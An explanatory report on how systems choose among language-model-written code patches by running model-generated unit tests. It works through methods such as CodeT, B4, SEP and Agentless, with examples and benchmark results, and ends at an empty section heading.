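# Selecting code patches with model-generated unit tests

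## What does it mean to choose a patch with generated tests?

Language models can produce many different fixes for the same bug, but a developer wants only one. Generated tests can be used to choose one. A model writes tests from the description of the problem, a program runs every proposed fix (a candidate patch) against every test, and the system submits the patch with the best results. The method is widely usable because nobody has to know the right fix beforehand. Without a known fix, though, the method can go wrong, because the model that writes the tests can misread the problem just as the model that writes the patches can.

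A small invented case shows the procedure. A Python function called `initials` takes a person's name, cuts it at each space and joins the first letters of the pieces, so that "Alan Turing" gives "AT". A user reports that the function crashes on names with extra spaces: "Ada Lovelace" typed with two spaces in the middle should give "AL" but raises an error. (The cut leaves an empty piece between the two spaces, and an empty piece has no first letter.) A model writes three candidate patches:

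- Patch A replaces each pair of spaces with a single space before the cut.
- Patch B cuts the name at any run of spaces, however long, and ignores spaces at either end.
- Patch C catches the error and returns an empty text.

The model also writes two tests separately, using the same report. Test 1 calls the function on "Ada Lovelace" with two spaces between the names, and the expected result is "AL". Test 2 calls it on "Grace Hopper" with one space before the name, and the expected result is "GH".

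| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | pass | fail | 1 |
| Patch B | pass | pass | 2 |
| Patch C | fail | fail | 0 |

The system submits Patch B. Patch A fails Test 2 because it only handles pairs of spaces, and the name has a single space in front of it, so the empty piece remains and the function still crashes. Patch C doesn't crash, but it returns the wrong answer on both tests.

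The simplest way to choose a program from a table of test results is to count each program's passes and keep the one with the most. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, with 16 candidate programs and 16 generated tests per problem.

Test 1 is a reproduction test, meant to fail while the reported bug is present and pass once it is fixed. A test that does both is called fail-to-pass. *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for models that write tests from bug reports, defines the term using two runs, one on the original code and one on the code with the correct fix applied. It counts a set of tests as reproducing the bug if at least one test goes from fail to pass and no test fails after the fix. A system choosing a patch can do the first run but not the second, because it does not yet have the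 correct fix. Failing on the original code proves little by itself, since a test with a syntax error fails there too.

The project would also have older tests, such as one with the input "Alan Turing" and the expected result "AT". This is a regression test, which checks that what worked before still works. All three patches pass it, so it doesn't help to choose among them. But it would rule out a fourth patch that deleted every space before the cut and so returned "A".

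The same example shows both ways a test can mislead. Patch A's pass on Test 1 is a false acceptance, because the patch still crashes on a name with three spaces in a row. Without Test 2, Patches A and B would tie, and the system might submit Patch A. Now suppose the model had misread the report and written Test 2 to expect an empty text, on the theory that a badly typed name has no initials. Patch B, the correct one, would fail (a false rejection), Patch C would pass, and all three patches would tie with one passed test each.

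### The expected result is the hard part

A unit test checks a small piece of code in isolation. It consists of an input, an action (usually a call to the function) and an expected result. The first two are easy to write. For `initials`, any name with odd spacing will do as the input, and the action is one line. The expected result is harder because whoever writes the test must know what a correct program would return, and they can't find that out by running the code if the only existing program is the broken one.

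Software engineers call this the oracle problem. A test oracle is whatever determines whether observed behaviour is correct; in a unit test it is normally the expected result. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, compare real oracles with an imaginary one that is always right. An oracle is sound if it accepts only correct behaviour and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour, and in general no oracle can be both. These definitions concern behaviour that a tester has observed, but a patch also has to work on inputs that nobody has tried, so a false acceptance can happen even when the expected result is correct. In Test 1, for example, "AL" is the right answer, but Patch A passes because its fault affects other inputs. A false rejection happens only when something is wrong with the test or the conditions under which it runs.

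Older test generators run the current program and record its output as the expected result. This works for detecting later changes, but it is useless for guiding a bug fix because the recorded output includes the bug. A language model can instead read the bug report and work out what the program should do, but this is where it most often goes wrong. In *Nexus*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, write complete tests from the problem descriptions in seven benchmarks, then traced the cause of each incorrect test by hand. On six of the benchmarks, a wrong expected output caused roughly 80 to 91 percent of the incorrect tests. On the seventh, they attributed no error to the input.

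Generated tests can be less reliable when the model has access to the existing code. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites work by Konstantinou and colleagues in which model-written expected results tended to match what a program did rather than what it should have done. In a follow-up study, model-generated tests detected about 14 percent of faults when they were generated from faulty code, and 25 percent otherwise. Those figures come mostly from single functions, but the concern also applies to fixing bugs in a large project, where the model usually needs to read the surrounding code to write a test that runs. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, lists the correctness of expected results as a central challenge because they can match the output of a faulty program.

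### Why a system has to choose

Selection is useful only if further attempts can solve problems that the first one misses. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave early evidence of this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, where they tested Codex, an OpenAI model for code, on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Codex-S, a version trained further on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7 percent of the problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, at least one sample was correct for 77.5 percent of the problems.

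Researchers write these two figures as pass@1 and pass@100. In general, pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* samples for a problem is correct, averaged over all problems. Drawing exactly *k* samples gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues draw a larger number *n*, count the *c* correct ones, and compute for each problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

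The fraction is the chance that *k* samples, drawn from the *n* without replacement, are all wrong. If 2 of 10 samples are correct and *k* is 5, the fraction is 56/252, or about 22 percent, and pass@5 is about 78 percent. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup>, gives 67 percent here, and the paper shows it is biased.

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k samples is correct, even if no one could have identified the correct one. For a given pool of candidates, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate is called the oracle ceiling, because a selector that already knew the answers would achieve it. (This use of "oracle" is different from the expected result inside a test.) A random pick scores pass@1 on average, so the useful range for a real selector lies between pass@1 and the oracle ceiling. Before anyone used generated tests for selection, the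 Codex researchers tried choosing the sample to which the model itself assigned the highest average log-probability per token. With this rule, Codex-S solved 44.5 percent of problems, about a sixth of the way from the random-pick score of 37.7 percent to the ceiling of 77.5 percent. Using the sum of the log-probabilities instead of the average could do slightly worse than a random pick.

HumanEval problems are short and self-contained. The usual benchmark for bugs in real projects is SWE-bench. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (*SWE-bench*, 2023) selected its 2,294 tasks from about 90,000 proposed code changes in 12 popular Python repositories. Each task consists of an issue (a bug report or feature request, 195 words long on average), the repository as it was at the time, and the official tests, which the model does not see. At least one official test fails before the developers' own fix, the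 reference patch, and passes after it. A median of 51 further tests check that existing behaviour is preserved. A patch must pass all of these tests. SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 more self-contained tasks, and SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 that professional developers screened, although flaws in the official tests remain. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes an example hardly larger than `initials`. In a library for symbolic mathematics, the function `kernS` crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)", and the official test checks that the same call returns the corresponding formula.

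*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how many SWE-bench Lite issues a model could solve with repeated sampling. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, solved 15.9 percent with one attempt per issue. With 250 attempts, it produced at least one correct patch for 56 percent, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 percent. The paper found that coverage, the share of issues with at least one correct patch, often grows with the number of samples *k* roughly as exp(*ak*<sup>*b*</sup>), with *a* and *b* fitted to the model and task. The 56 percent is an upper limit on what choosing among those patches could achieve, because the benchmark's official tests identified the correct ones, and someone fixing a new bug has no such tests.

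The same paper shows, in mathematics rather than code, that a weak selector can often fail to choose a correct answer even when the samples contain one. On a sample of competition problems, the share with at least one correct answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9 percent with 100 samples to 98.44 percent with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to choose answers by majority vote and with a reward model, a second model trained to score answers. The largest improvement in the share of problems solved over the same range was from 40.50 to 41.41 percent. Majority voting gains little because a correct answer that appears in one sample out of a hundred never becomes the most common one. A good test could still pass a single correct patch among a hundred wrong ones, but this paper's results don't show whether a model can write such a test.

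Stronger models have not removed the gap. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, pooled the patches that six systems had submitted for SWE-bench Verified. The best system solved 396 of the 500 tasks, but at least one of the six had a correct patch for 443, so a perfect selector would have solved 47 more tasks without any new patches being generated. That limit of 443 applies only to selectors that return a candidate unchanged. For one Django bug, all six candidates failed, but the researchers assembled a working patch from pieces of them.

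### Choosing, revising and rewarding

Generated tests have several uses, and this report covers their use in choosing among finished patches. The tests don't affect what the patches contain, so if every candidate is wrong, even a perfect test can only reveal that.

A system can also return the failure to the model and ask for a new version, repeating this until the patch passes. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied this approach in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, using four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the feedback came from comparing outputs with the model's own expected results, revision worked poorly on the easier problems of HumanEval and a similar set but showed promise on harder competition problems. The researchers attributed the difference to wrong tests, which report failures in correct programs. Results were more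 promising on both kinds of problem when the feedback gave the values of variables during the run, with no pass or fail verdict. A wrong test can do more damage in revision than in selection, because the model may rewrite a correct program to pass it, while in selection other tests may outweigh it.

The third use of generated tests is to supply a reward in training, where the results change the model and not just one answer. Wang and colleagues train one model to write both programs and tests. A generated test earns a positive reward if every correct program passes it, and the reward grows with the number of incorrect programs that fail it. Human-supplied tests determine which programs are correct during this training. The researchers then used the trained test writer to reward another model, and they report gains competitive with those from human-supplied tests. In a related method, UTRL,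 which *RM -RF* (2026) summarises, one model learns to write tests that expose bugs in the other's code, while the other learns to pass them.

Systems often revise patches as well as choose among them. *XAgent* (2026) describes the usual workflow for repository bugs, in which an agent writes a reproduction test from the issue, finds the faulty code, and then generates patches over several rounds, checking them against the reproduction test and the project's regression tests. The agent may have rewritten each candidate until it passed before comparing them. Passing is then weaker evidence that a patch is correct than it was for the three patches to `initials`, which the model wrote without seeing either test.

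## How can tests that may be wrong still rank programs correctly?

A wrong test can leave the ranking intact because every correct program fails it, which lowers all their scores equally. It helps a wrong program only if that program returns the same wrong output that the test expects. In the `initials` example, Test 2, which was based on a misreading, produced a three-way tie because Patch C returned the empty text that the test expected. If Patch C had returned a question mark instead, it would have passed no tests.

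Counting passes can therefore work even when most of the tests are wrong. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B4*, simulated selection with rates based on programs and tests that CodeGen, an early open model, wrote for HumanEval. Only 30 percent of the simulated tests are correct. A wrong program passes a correct test 40 percent of the time and a wrong test 10 percent of the time. With 30 tests at those rates, nine are correct, and a correct program passes exactly those nine. A wrong program passes on average 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 of the correct tests and 0.1 × 21 = 2.1 of the wrong ones, or 5.7 in all. In general, a correct program has the higher expected count when

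$$n_c\,(1-\theta_1) > n_w\,\theta_0$$

where *n<sub>c</sub>* and *n<sub>w</sub>* are the numbers of correct and wrong tests, and *θ*<sub>1</sub> and *θ*<sub>0</sub> are the rates at which wrong programs pass each kind.

Averages are not enough, however, because a selector picks the program with the highest count, and that may be a lucky wrong one. By the paper's normal approximation, a single wrong program in this example has about a 5 percent chance of passing nine tests or more. With 8 wrong programs, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 34 percent, and with 80 it is about 98 percent. The paper proves both tendencies for its model. As the number of correct tests grows, counting becomes certain to find a correct program, and as the number of wrong programs grows, it becomes certain to fail. (The calculation treats each result as an independent draw. Real programs often repeat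 one another's mistakes, so 80 wrong programs amount to fewer than 80 draws.)

### Taking the largest group

The other simple rule needs no expected results. It runs all the programs on the same inputs, groups those that give the same outputs, and submits a program from the largest group. The reasoning is that correct programs have to agree, while wrong programs can be wrong in many ways. AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, chose among its programs this way, with a separately trained model writing the inputs.

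Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, derived the same rule from decision theory and called it MBR-Exec, after "minimum Bayes risk". The loss between two programs is 0 if they give the same output on every test input and 1 otherwise. For each program *p* in the set of candidates *P*, the method adds up the losses against all candidates and keeps the program with the smallest total:

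$$\hat{p} = \arg\min_{p \in P} \sum_{q \in P} \ell(p, q)$$

If *p* belongs to a group of *g* programs among *N*, its total loss is *N* − *g*, so programs in the largest group have the smallest loss. A program that crashes counts as different from all others. When several programs tie, the method picks the one the model assigned the highest probability.

Shi and colleagues tested selection by agreement with Codex on Spider, a benchmark of database queries. A single sampled query was correct 48.5 percent of the time on average, and choosing among 25 by agreement raised this to 63.6 percent. They took the test inputs from the benchmarks, so the result doesn't show how well the method works on model-written inputs.

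Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CODET*, tested that case by re-creating AlphaCode's clustering with inputs from generated tests. The clustering usually beat a single program, but it had a weakness on hard problems, where models write many trivial programs that return "None", 0 or an empty string whatever the input. These programs agree with each other, so they can form the largest group. An expected result would expose most of them, but the clustering method doesn't use expected results.

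### CodeT: combining both rules

Chen, Zhang and colleagues proposed CodeT, which uses both the number of tests passed and the number of programs that agree. It has four steps.

1. **Write the tests.** The model that writes the programs also writes the tests. Its prompt contains the function's name and description, then `pass` in place of the function body, then a comment asking it to check the correctness of the function, and finally the word `assert`, which begins a test in Python. The model continues from there with inputs and expected outputs. The researchers removed any worked examples from the description so that the model could not copy real tests.
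2. **Run everything.** For HumanEval, the model wrote 100 programs and 100 batches of tests per problem. The researchers kept up to five valid tests from each batch, which left about 390 tests per problem for most models. CodeT runs every program on every test, so one problem takes roughly 39,000 short runs.
3. **Group the programs.** Programs that pass exactly the same tests go into one group. The paper calls the group together with the tests it passes a consensus set.
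4. **Score the groups.** If *S<sub>x</sub>* is the set of programs in a group and *S<sub>y</sub>* the set of tests they pass, the score is

$$f(S) = |S_x| \times |S_y|$$

CodeT submits any program from the group with the highest score.

The paper illustrates the score with the task "return the square of a number", for which a model has written three programs and five tests. The tests in this table are made up to fit the paper's pattern of passes. Programs 1 and 2 square the number, but Program 3 doubles it by mistake.

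| | 3 → 9 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 4 | 1 → 2 | 3 → 6 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 (squares) | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 |
| Program 2 (squares) | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 |
| Program 3 (doubles) | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | 4 |

Counting passes would choose Program 3, because two of the five tests share its mistake. CodeT scores the squaring programs 2 × 3 = 6 and the doubling program 1 × 4 = 4, so it submits a correct program.

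Two HumanEval problems show why neither simple rule is enough. In `below_zero`, the program has to report whether a bank balance ever falls below zero, and in `remove_vowels`, it has to delete the vowels from a text.

| | Correct group | Wrong group | The mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| `below_zero` | 79 programs, 248 tests | 6 programs, 255 tests | Reports any withdrawal |
| `remove_vowels` | 31 programs, 170 tests | 41 programs, 147 tests | Leaves capital vowels in |

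Counting passes would pick the wrong group for `below_zero`, and taking the largest group would pick the wrong one for `remove_vowels`. CodeT ranked the correct group first both times, but for `remove_vowels` it did so only because the researchers used the square root of the number of programs in the score. Simply multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests passed gives the wrong group 6,027 and the correct group 5,270. With the square root, the correct group scores about 947 and the wrong one about 941. The researchers reduced the weight of group size because they considered passing more tests to be stronger evidence than having more programs that agree. This consistently improved results on the three Codex models.

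The method assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently and at random, and that wrong programs vary so much that two of them rarely pass the same set of tests by chance. The researchers compare these assumptions to those behind RANSAC, a 1981 algorithm for fitting a model to noisy data. The second assumption fails when programs and tests share a misreading of the problem, because many programs then behave wrongly in the same way and pass many tests.

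### What CodeT gained in 2022

The table gives the percentage of HumanEval problems that three versions of Codex solved, from weakest to strongest. The two middle columns show the results when CodeT scores its groups by only one of the two numbers.

| | One program | AlphaCode-style clustering | Tests passed only | Group size only | CodeT | Oracle ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-cushman-001 | 33.5 | 39.6 | 29.9 | 41.2 | 44.5 | 77.4 |
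| code-davinci-001 | 39.0 | 41.6 | 35.0 | 44.4 | 50.2 | 84.1 |
| code-davinci-002 | 47.0 | 55.1 | 58.4 | 55.9 | 65.8 | 92.1 |

CodeT did best with every model. With code-davinci-002, it closed about two fifths of the gap between one program and the oracle ceiling. With the two weaker models, choosing among 100 programs by the number of tests passed did worse than taking the single program the model considered most likely. With code-davinci-002, the strongest model, counting passes was the better of the two partial rules. This fits the theory above, since counting depends on having enough correct tests, and code-davinci-002 wrote the best ones.

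Gains were smaller on harder problems. APPS is a collection of tasks from coding websites, sorted into three levels of difficulty. With code-davinci-002, CodeT raised the score from 27.2 to 34.6 percent on introductory problems, but only from 1.8 to 2.2 percent on competition problems. For 12.1 percent of the competition problems, the 50 samples included at least one correct program, but CodeT failed to select a correct one for most of these.

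A further experiment suggests that the tests were largely responsible. The researchers added one real example of an input and its output to each problem description, then discarded every program that failed the example. On CodeContests, another set of competition problems, CodeT solved 3.2 percent with the examples in the descriptions but without the filter. Choosing from the programs that passed the filter, without any generated tests, solved 9.9 percent, and running CodeT on those programs solved 9.6 percent. The few correct tests helped more than the many generated ones, which slightly lowered the score when used after the filter. On introductory APPS problems, however, CodeT still added 6 points after the same filter.

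### Toxic tests

A wrong test matters only if some program passes it, so Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured such tests separately. They call a generated test toxic if at least one generated program passes it but the benchmark's reference program fails it. In the squaring example, "1 → 2" and "3 → 6" are toxic because the doubling program passes them. A test expecting "3 → 7" would also be wrong, but harmless because all three programs fail it. Toxicity can be measured only on a benchmark, because measuring it requires a correct program. The Codex models' tests were more accurate than those from CodeGen and InCoder, another open model, and a smaller proportion were toxic.

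The researchers then gave four weaker models the tests that code-davinci-002 had written, while each model kept its own programs. CodeT's score rose in every case, by 1.8 to 4.3 points for the two weaker Codex versions and by 6.2 to 15.9 points for InCoder and CodeGen. The largest gain was InCoder's rise from 34.4 to 50.3 percent on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. CodeGen's gains may partly come from having more tests, since it had written only about 56 usable ones per HumanEval problem itself. InCoder had already written about as many tests as code-davinci-002, so its gains more likely came from better tests.

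More tests helped, but with diminishing returns. With code-davinci-002 on HumanEval, ten tests per problem raised the score from 47.0 to 56.5 percent, and up to 500 tests raised it to 65.8 percent.

### Where CodeT fails

On 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, code-cushman-001 wrote a correct program but CodeT ranked another group of programs first. The researchers examined these cases by hand and attributed about 20 percent of them to causes such as ambiguous descriptions, missed edge cases and missing import statements. In the rest, the model had failed to understand the problem.

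`sort_array` is one of the ambiguous problems. The function has to sort a list of numbers in ascending order if "sum( first index value, last index value)" is odd, and in descending order if it is even. The correct reading adds only the first and last numbers, but the phrase can also mean the sum of the whole list. For the list 3, 1, 2, the first and last numbers add up to 5, so the correct result is 1, 2, 3. All three numbers add up to 6, so the other reading gives 3, 2, 1. Four programs in the top-ranked group added up the whole list, while the correct group ranked second with three programs.

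The function `prime_length` checks whether the length of a text is a prime number. The top-ranked group had 20 programs that got an edge case wrong by treating 1 as prime, and they passed 205 tests. A correct group of 9 programs passed more tests, 222, but came third because the number of wrong programs that agreed outweighed the difference in tests passed.

Sampling more programs would not necessarily help. Chen, Hong and colleagues analyse CodeT's plain product score as the number of programs grows while the tests stay fixed. The ranking depends on each group's share of all programs multiplied by the number of tests it passes. If this product is larger for the correct group than for a given wrong group, the chance that the wrong group ranks higher approaches zero, and if it is smaller, the chance approaches one. In `prime_length`, drawing more programs in the same proportions would make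 the wrong choice more likely.

### B4: what would the best rule be?

CodeT's score is a heuristic, and the method doesn't prove that multiplying the two numbers is the right way to combine them. Chen, Hong and colleagues used Bayes' theorem to work out the best possible rule for a selector that has only the table of passes and failures. For every possible assumption about which programs and tests are correct, the rule multiplies the probability of the observed table under that assumption by the assumption's prior probability. It then selects the assumption with the highest result.

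With *N* programs and *M* tests there are 2<sup>*N*+*M*</sup> such assumptions, but the method has to score only one for each of CodeT's groups. All correct programs must pass the same tests, namely the correct ones, so they must all be in the same group. Programs within a group have identical results in the table, so the method treats them as either all correct or all wrong.

Suppose that a certain group is correct. It contains *n<sub>x</sub>* programs, which pass *n<sub>y</sub>* tests, so those tests are correct and all others are wrong. The other programs are wrong, and their results must be due to chance. Among their *m*<sub>1</sub> results on correct tests, *n*<sub>1</sub> are passes, and among their *m*<sub>0</sub> results on wrong tests, *n*<sub>0</sub> are passes. The group's score is

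$$B(n_1+1,\; m_1-n_1+1)\cdot B(n_0+1,\; m_0-n_0+\beta_0)\cdot B(n_x+\alpha,\; N-n_x+1)\cdot B(n_y+\alpha,\; M-n_y+1)$$

*B* is the Beta function,

$$B(a,b)=\int_0^1 t^{a-1}(1-t)^{b-1}\,dt$$

and the four of them give the method its name, B4. Each one averages over an unknown rate, such as the rate at which wrong programs pass correct tests. The settings *β*<sub>0</sub> and *α* express prior beliefs. A large *β*<sub>0</sub> means that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests, which the researchers found to hold for most HumanEval problems with five models. A large *α* favours larger groups, as CodeT does.

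In the squaring example, with both settings at 10, the squaring programs score about 5.9 × 10<sup>−10</sup> and the doubling program about 1.3 × 10<sup>−11</sup>. B4 therefore ranks the correct group higher by about 44 to 1, whereas CodeT's scores were only 6 to 4. Most of the difference comes from the first factor. If squaring is correct, only three results on correct tests are due to chance, all from the doubling program, compared with eight if doubling is correct.

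The researchers compared the rules on problems where some of a model's programs were correct and others wrong. These are their results for Codex, in percent. The range for B4 covers three settings of *β*<sub>0</sub>.

| | Random pick | Tests passed | Largest group | CodeT | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 39.2 | 57.8 | 55.0 | 71.7 | 70.6–73.1 |
| APPS, introductory | 36.2 | 46.4 | 41.6 | 59.5 | 63.7–64.4 |
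| APPS, competition | 7.9 | 16.8 | 3.1 | 17.3 | 23.1–25.2 |

On competition problems, taking the largest group did worse than a random pick, because few programs were correct and the largest group was usually wrong. B4 helped most on these problems. Its average relative improvement over CodeT was 6 to 7.5 percent across all models and benchmarks, and 10 to 12 percent on problems where fewer than half of the programs were correct. All of these scores exclude problems with no correct program, so they are higher than they would be on a full benchmark.

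B4 is optimal only if each result is independent of the others, given whether the program and the test are correct, and if wrong programs fail wrong tests. The B4 paper acknowledges that a model which misreads a problem can write programs and tests that violate both assumptions.

Cai (2026), in *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection*, a preprint by an independent researcher, tested whether B4's shortcut of treating a whole group as correct leads to worse choices. The exact calculation also allows for only some programs in a group being correct, and adds up these possibilities for each program. On 807 tables of test results, it chose the same programs as B4 under each of three standard settings. A second collection of 1,345 tables gave the same result. Better selection would therefore have to come from different prior beliefs or more informative tests. In Cai's data, all candidates had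 identical results on the generated tests in 178 of 497 tasks from real repositories, so no rule based on those results could tell them apart.

The second collection also raises doubts about B4's main assumption. In 156 of the 1,345 tables, at least two programs passed the held-out tests but differed on the generated ones, which should not happen if the programs were correct. But each problem had only one to eight held-out tests, so some of these programs were probably wrong.

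### With newer models, counting does better

CodeT and B4 both require programs to pass exactly the same tests before they count as agreeing. Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* that this is too strict. If two programs agree on 90 percent of all possible tests, they have only about a 35 percent chance of agreeing on all of ten randomly chosen tests, so they often land in different groups. The share of tests on which they agree is a much steadier measure. The researchers compare the two measures by their signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared average divided by the variance. In this example, the ratio is 90 for the share and about 0.5 for exact agreement. They prove that the ratio for the share is always higher by a factor of at least the square of the number of test suites. In their experiments, exact agreement correlated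 slightly better with true correctness, but it was so noisy that it usually led to worse choices.

The researchers tested several rules with three recent open models, each of which wrote 10 programs and 10 test suites per problem. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on quantum programming problems, picking a program at random solved 42.0 percent of the problems. MBR-Exec, which here grouped programs by which tests they passed, solved 47.7 percent, and CodeT solved 51.3 percent. Counting the tests each program passed solved 54.1 percent, the same as a version of CodeT that used partial agreement. Counting beat MBR-Exec on all three benchmarks with all three models, and the researchers report that it also beat B4.

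This reverses the order from 2022, when counting was the worst rule for the two weaker Codex models. Two changes probably contributed, although no single experiment separates their effects. Newer models may write more correct tests, which counting needs. There were also 10 programs to choose from instead of 100, so it was less likely that some wrong program would pass many tests by luck. CodeT's grouping may therefore add little to a plain count when a system samples only a few programs.

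Keeping the numbers of programs and test suites small also saves computation. Every program has to run on every test suite, so doubling both numbers quadruples the runs. With one of the models, selection had begun to take more computation than generating the programs and tests after 10 rounds, even with 64 processor cores for the runs.

### Grouping without generated tests

*Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) returns to the rule of taking the largest group, but uses a solver instead of a model to find the inputs. The method, SEP, first discards every program that fails the public examples in the problem statement. It then compares the remaining programs by symbolic execution, which runs a program on unknown values instead of specific ones and records the conditions that lead to each branch. The solver searches for an input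 that meets these conditions and makes two programs behave differently. SEP puts the two programs in different groups if the solver finds such an input, and treats them as equivalent if it finds none within a time limit. It then submits a program from the largest group.

In one problem from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, all 10 candidates passed the public examples. The solver then found an input, the list 0, 0, −1, for which one program returned 0 and another returned 1. Further comparisons divided the candidates into four groups, and the largest contained seven programs, all correct. This grouping required no expected results beyond those in the public examples.

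Cho and colleagues compared SEP with CodeT on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more official tests, and on 438 LiveCodeBench problems. They used seven open models (4 to 20 billion parameters) from the Llama, Phi-4, Qwen3 and gpt-oss families, with 10 programs per problem. The table gives percentages averaged over the seven models.

| | One program | CodeT | SEP | Oracle ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
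| HumanEval+ | 75.4 | 79.3 | 82.6 | 87.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 56.5 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.4 |

CodeT closed about a third of the gap to the oracle ceiling, and SEP closed about three fifths. SEP beat CodeT with every model on both benchmarks. The smallest margin was 0.3 points with gpt-oss-20b and the largest was 7.6 points with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both on LiveCodeBench. SRank, another method that uses generated tests, did slightly better than SEP with gpt-oss-20b.

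SEP's success may not be due entirely to symbolic comparison, because SEP first filters programs using the public examples. Cho and colleagues found that this step removed many wrong programs that could otherwise have joined or formed the largest group. It also removes many of the trivial programs that weakened AlphaCode's clustering. In the 2022 experiments on CodeContests, the same kind of filter helped more than all the generated tests.

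SEP also applies to fewer programs than CodeT. The SEP evaluation excluded LiveCodeBench problems without a single function to compare, and symbolic execution slows down as loops and branches multiply the possible paths through a program. If most of the programs that pass the examples share a mistake, SEP still selects one of them.

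## How do coding agents choose among patches to a real repository?

A HumanEval problem names the function to write, and the whole program fits in the prompt. A real project has hundreds of files, and its bug reports seldom point to the faulty line. In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) classified all 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite and found that fewer than 10 percent give the exact lines to change, while about half give the file. A coding agent, meaning a language model that can run commands and act on the results, must therefore find the right code before writing a patch. It also needs a working copy of the project with the right library versions, or tests will fail regardless of the patch.

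Writing a test is harder too, because the test has to call the project's own code with the right setup, and the expected result has to come from an issue that may be vague. Xia and colleagues judged that 10 percent of the issues lack information needed for a solution, such as the exact wording of a new error message. Bug reports also rarely come with a test. *Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google* (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers at the company usually write the reproduction test together with the fix, because the person who reports a bug often doesn't know its cause.

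A patch to a large project can fix the reported bug but break something else. The project's regression tests, which short programs lack, can catch some of this damage but provide little evidence of whether the patch fixes the bug.

Finally, generated tests are scarce for real repositories. CodeT ran about 390 generated tests on each of 100 short programs, while the systems in this section use between one and about 20 per bug. They use fewer because a model may need several tries to write a test that runs, and each run can take a minute or more.

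### Agentless: filter first, then vote

Xia and colleagues built Agentless as a fixed sequence of steps, so the model's output never determines which step comes next. With GPT-4o, the steps are as follows.

1. **Write the patches.** The model narrows the project down to three files, then to functions within them, and then proposes four separate sets of places to edit. It writes ten patches for each set, or 40 in all.
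2. **Write a reproduction test.** The model writes 40 versions of a script that should print "Issue reproduced" on the original code and "Issue resolved" after a correct fix. The system runs each version on the original code and discards those that don't print "Issue reproduced". It strips comments, extra spaces and differences in test names from the rest and keeps the most common version.
3. **Run the regression tests.** The system runs the project's existing tests on the original code and keeps the ones that pass. The model then removes any that a correct fix might have to change. Only the patches that fail the fewest of the remaining tests stay in the running.
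4. **Run the reproduction test.** The system keeps the patches for which the script prints "Issue resolved". If there are none, it ignores the script.
5. **Vote.** The system rewrites the surviving patches in a standard form, without comments or differences in layout, and submits the most common one.

The vote in the last step compares the text of the patches. The methods for short programs grouped programs by behaviour, but a single reproduction test can only sort patches into two groups. But comparing text splits the vote between correct patches that solve the problem in different ways.

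A reproduction test's expected result can require exact wording, as in the paper's example for sqlfluff, a tool that checks database queries for bad style. The script checks a query containing the functions IFNULL and NVL and expects two warnings. The first must read "Use 'COALESCE' instead of 'IFNULL'.", so a patch that gave the same advice in other words would fail.

Xia and colleagues measured the contribution of each selection step on SWE-bench Lite.

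| Selection steps | Issues solved, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Vote only | 77 |
| Regression tests, then vote | 81 |
| Regression tests, reproduction test, then vote | 96 |
| Oracle ceiling | 126 |

The regression tests let Agentless solve 4 more issues, and the generated reproduction test let it solve another 15. The reproduction test was also the expensive part of selection, at about 25 cents per issue out of a total of 70 cents. For another 30 issues, Agentless wrote a correct patch but submitted a wrong one.

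The gain from the reproduction test is surprising, because most of these tests were wrong. Agentless found a script that printed "Issue reproduced" for 213 of the 300 issues, but the reference patch passed only 94 of those scripts. The fallback in step 4 explains part of the gain, because the system ignores a wrong test if every patch fails it. The gain of 15 issues is a net figure, so it doesn't show how many correct patches Agentless lost to toxic tests, which a wrong patch passes and a correct one fails.

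Sampling more patches or tests helped only up to a point. With four patches per issue, Agentless solved 80 issues, and its score stopped rising at around 40 patches. Xia and colleagues explain that patches sampled later can rarely outvote the one already leading. With a single attempt at the reproduction test, the system had a usable script for 100 issues and solved 90. Raising the attempts from one to 40 more than doubled the number of scripts, but beyond five attempts the number that passed with the reference patch hardly grew. Most of the additional scripts therefore failed on the original code but did not pass with a correct fix either.

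### CodeMonkeys: test while writing, then test again

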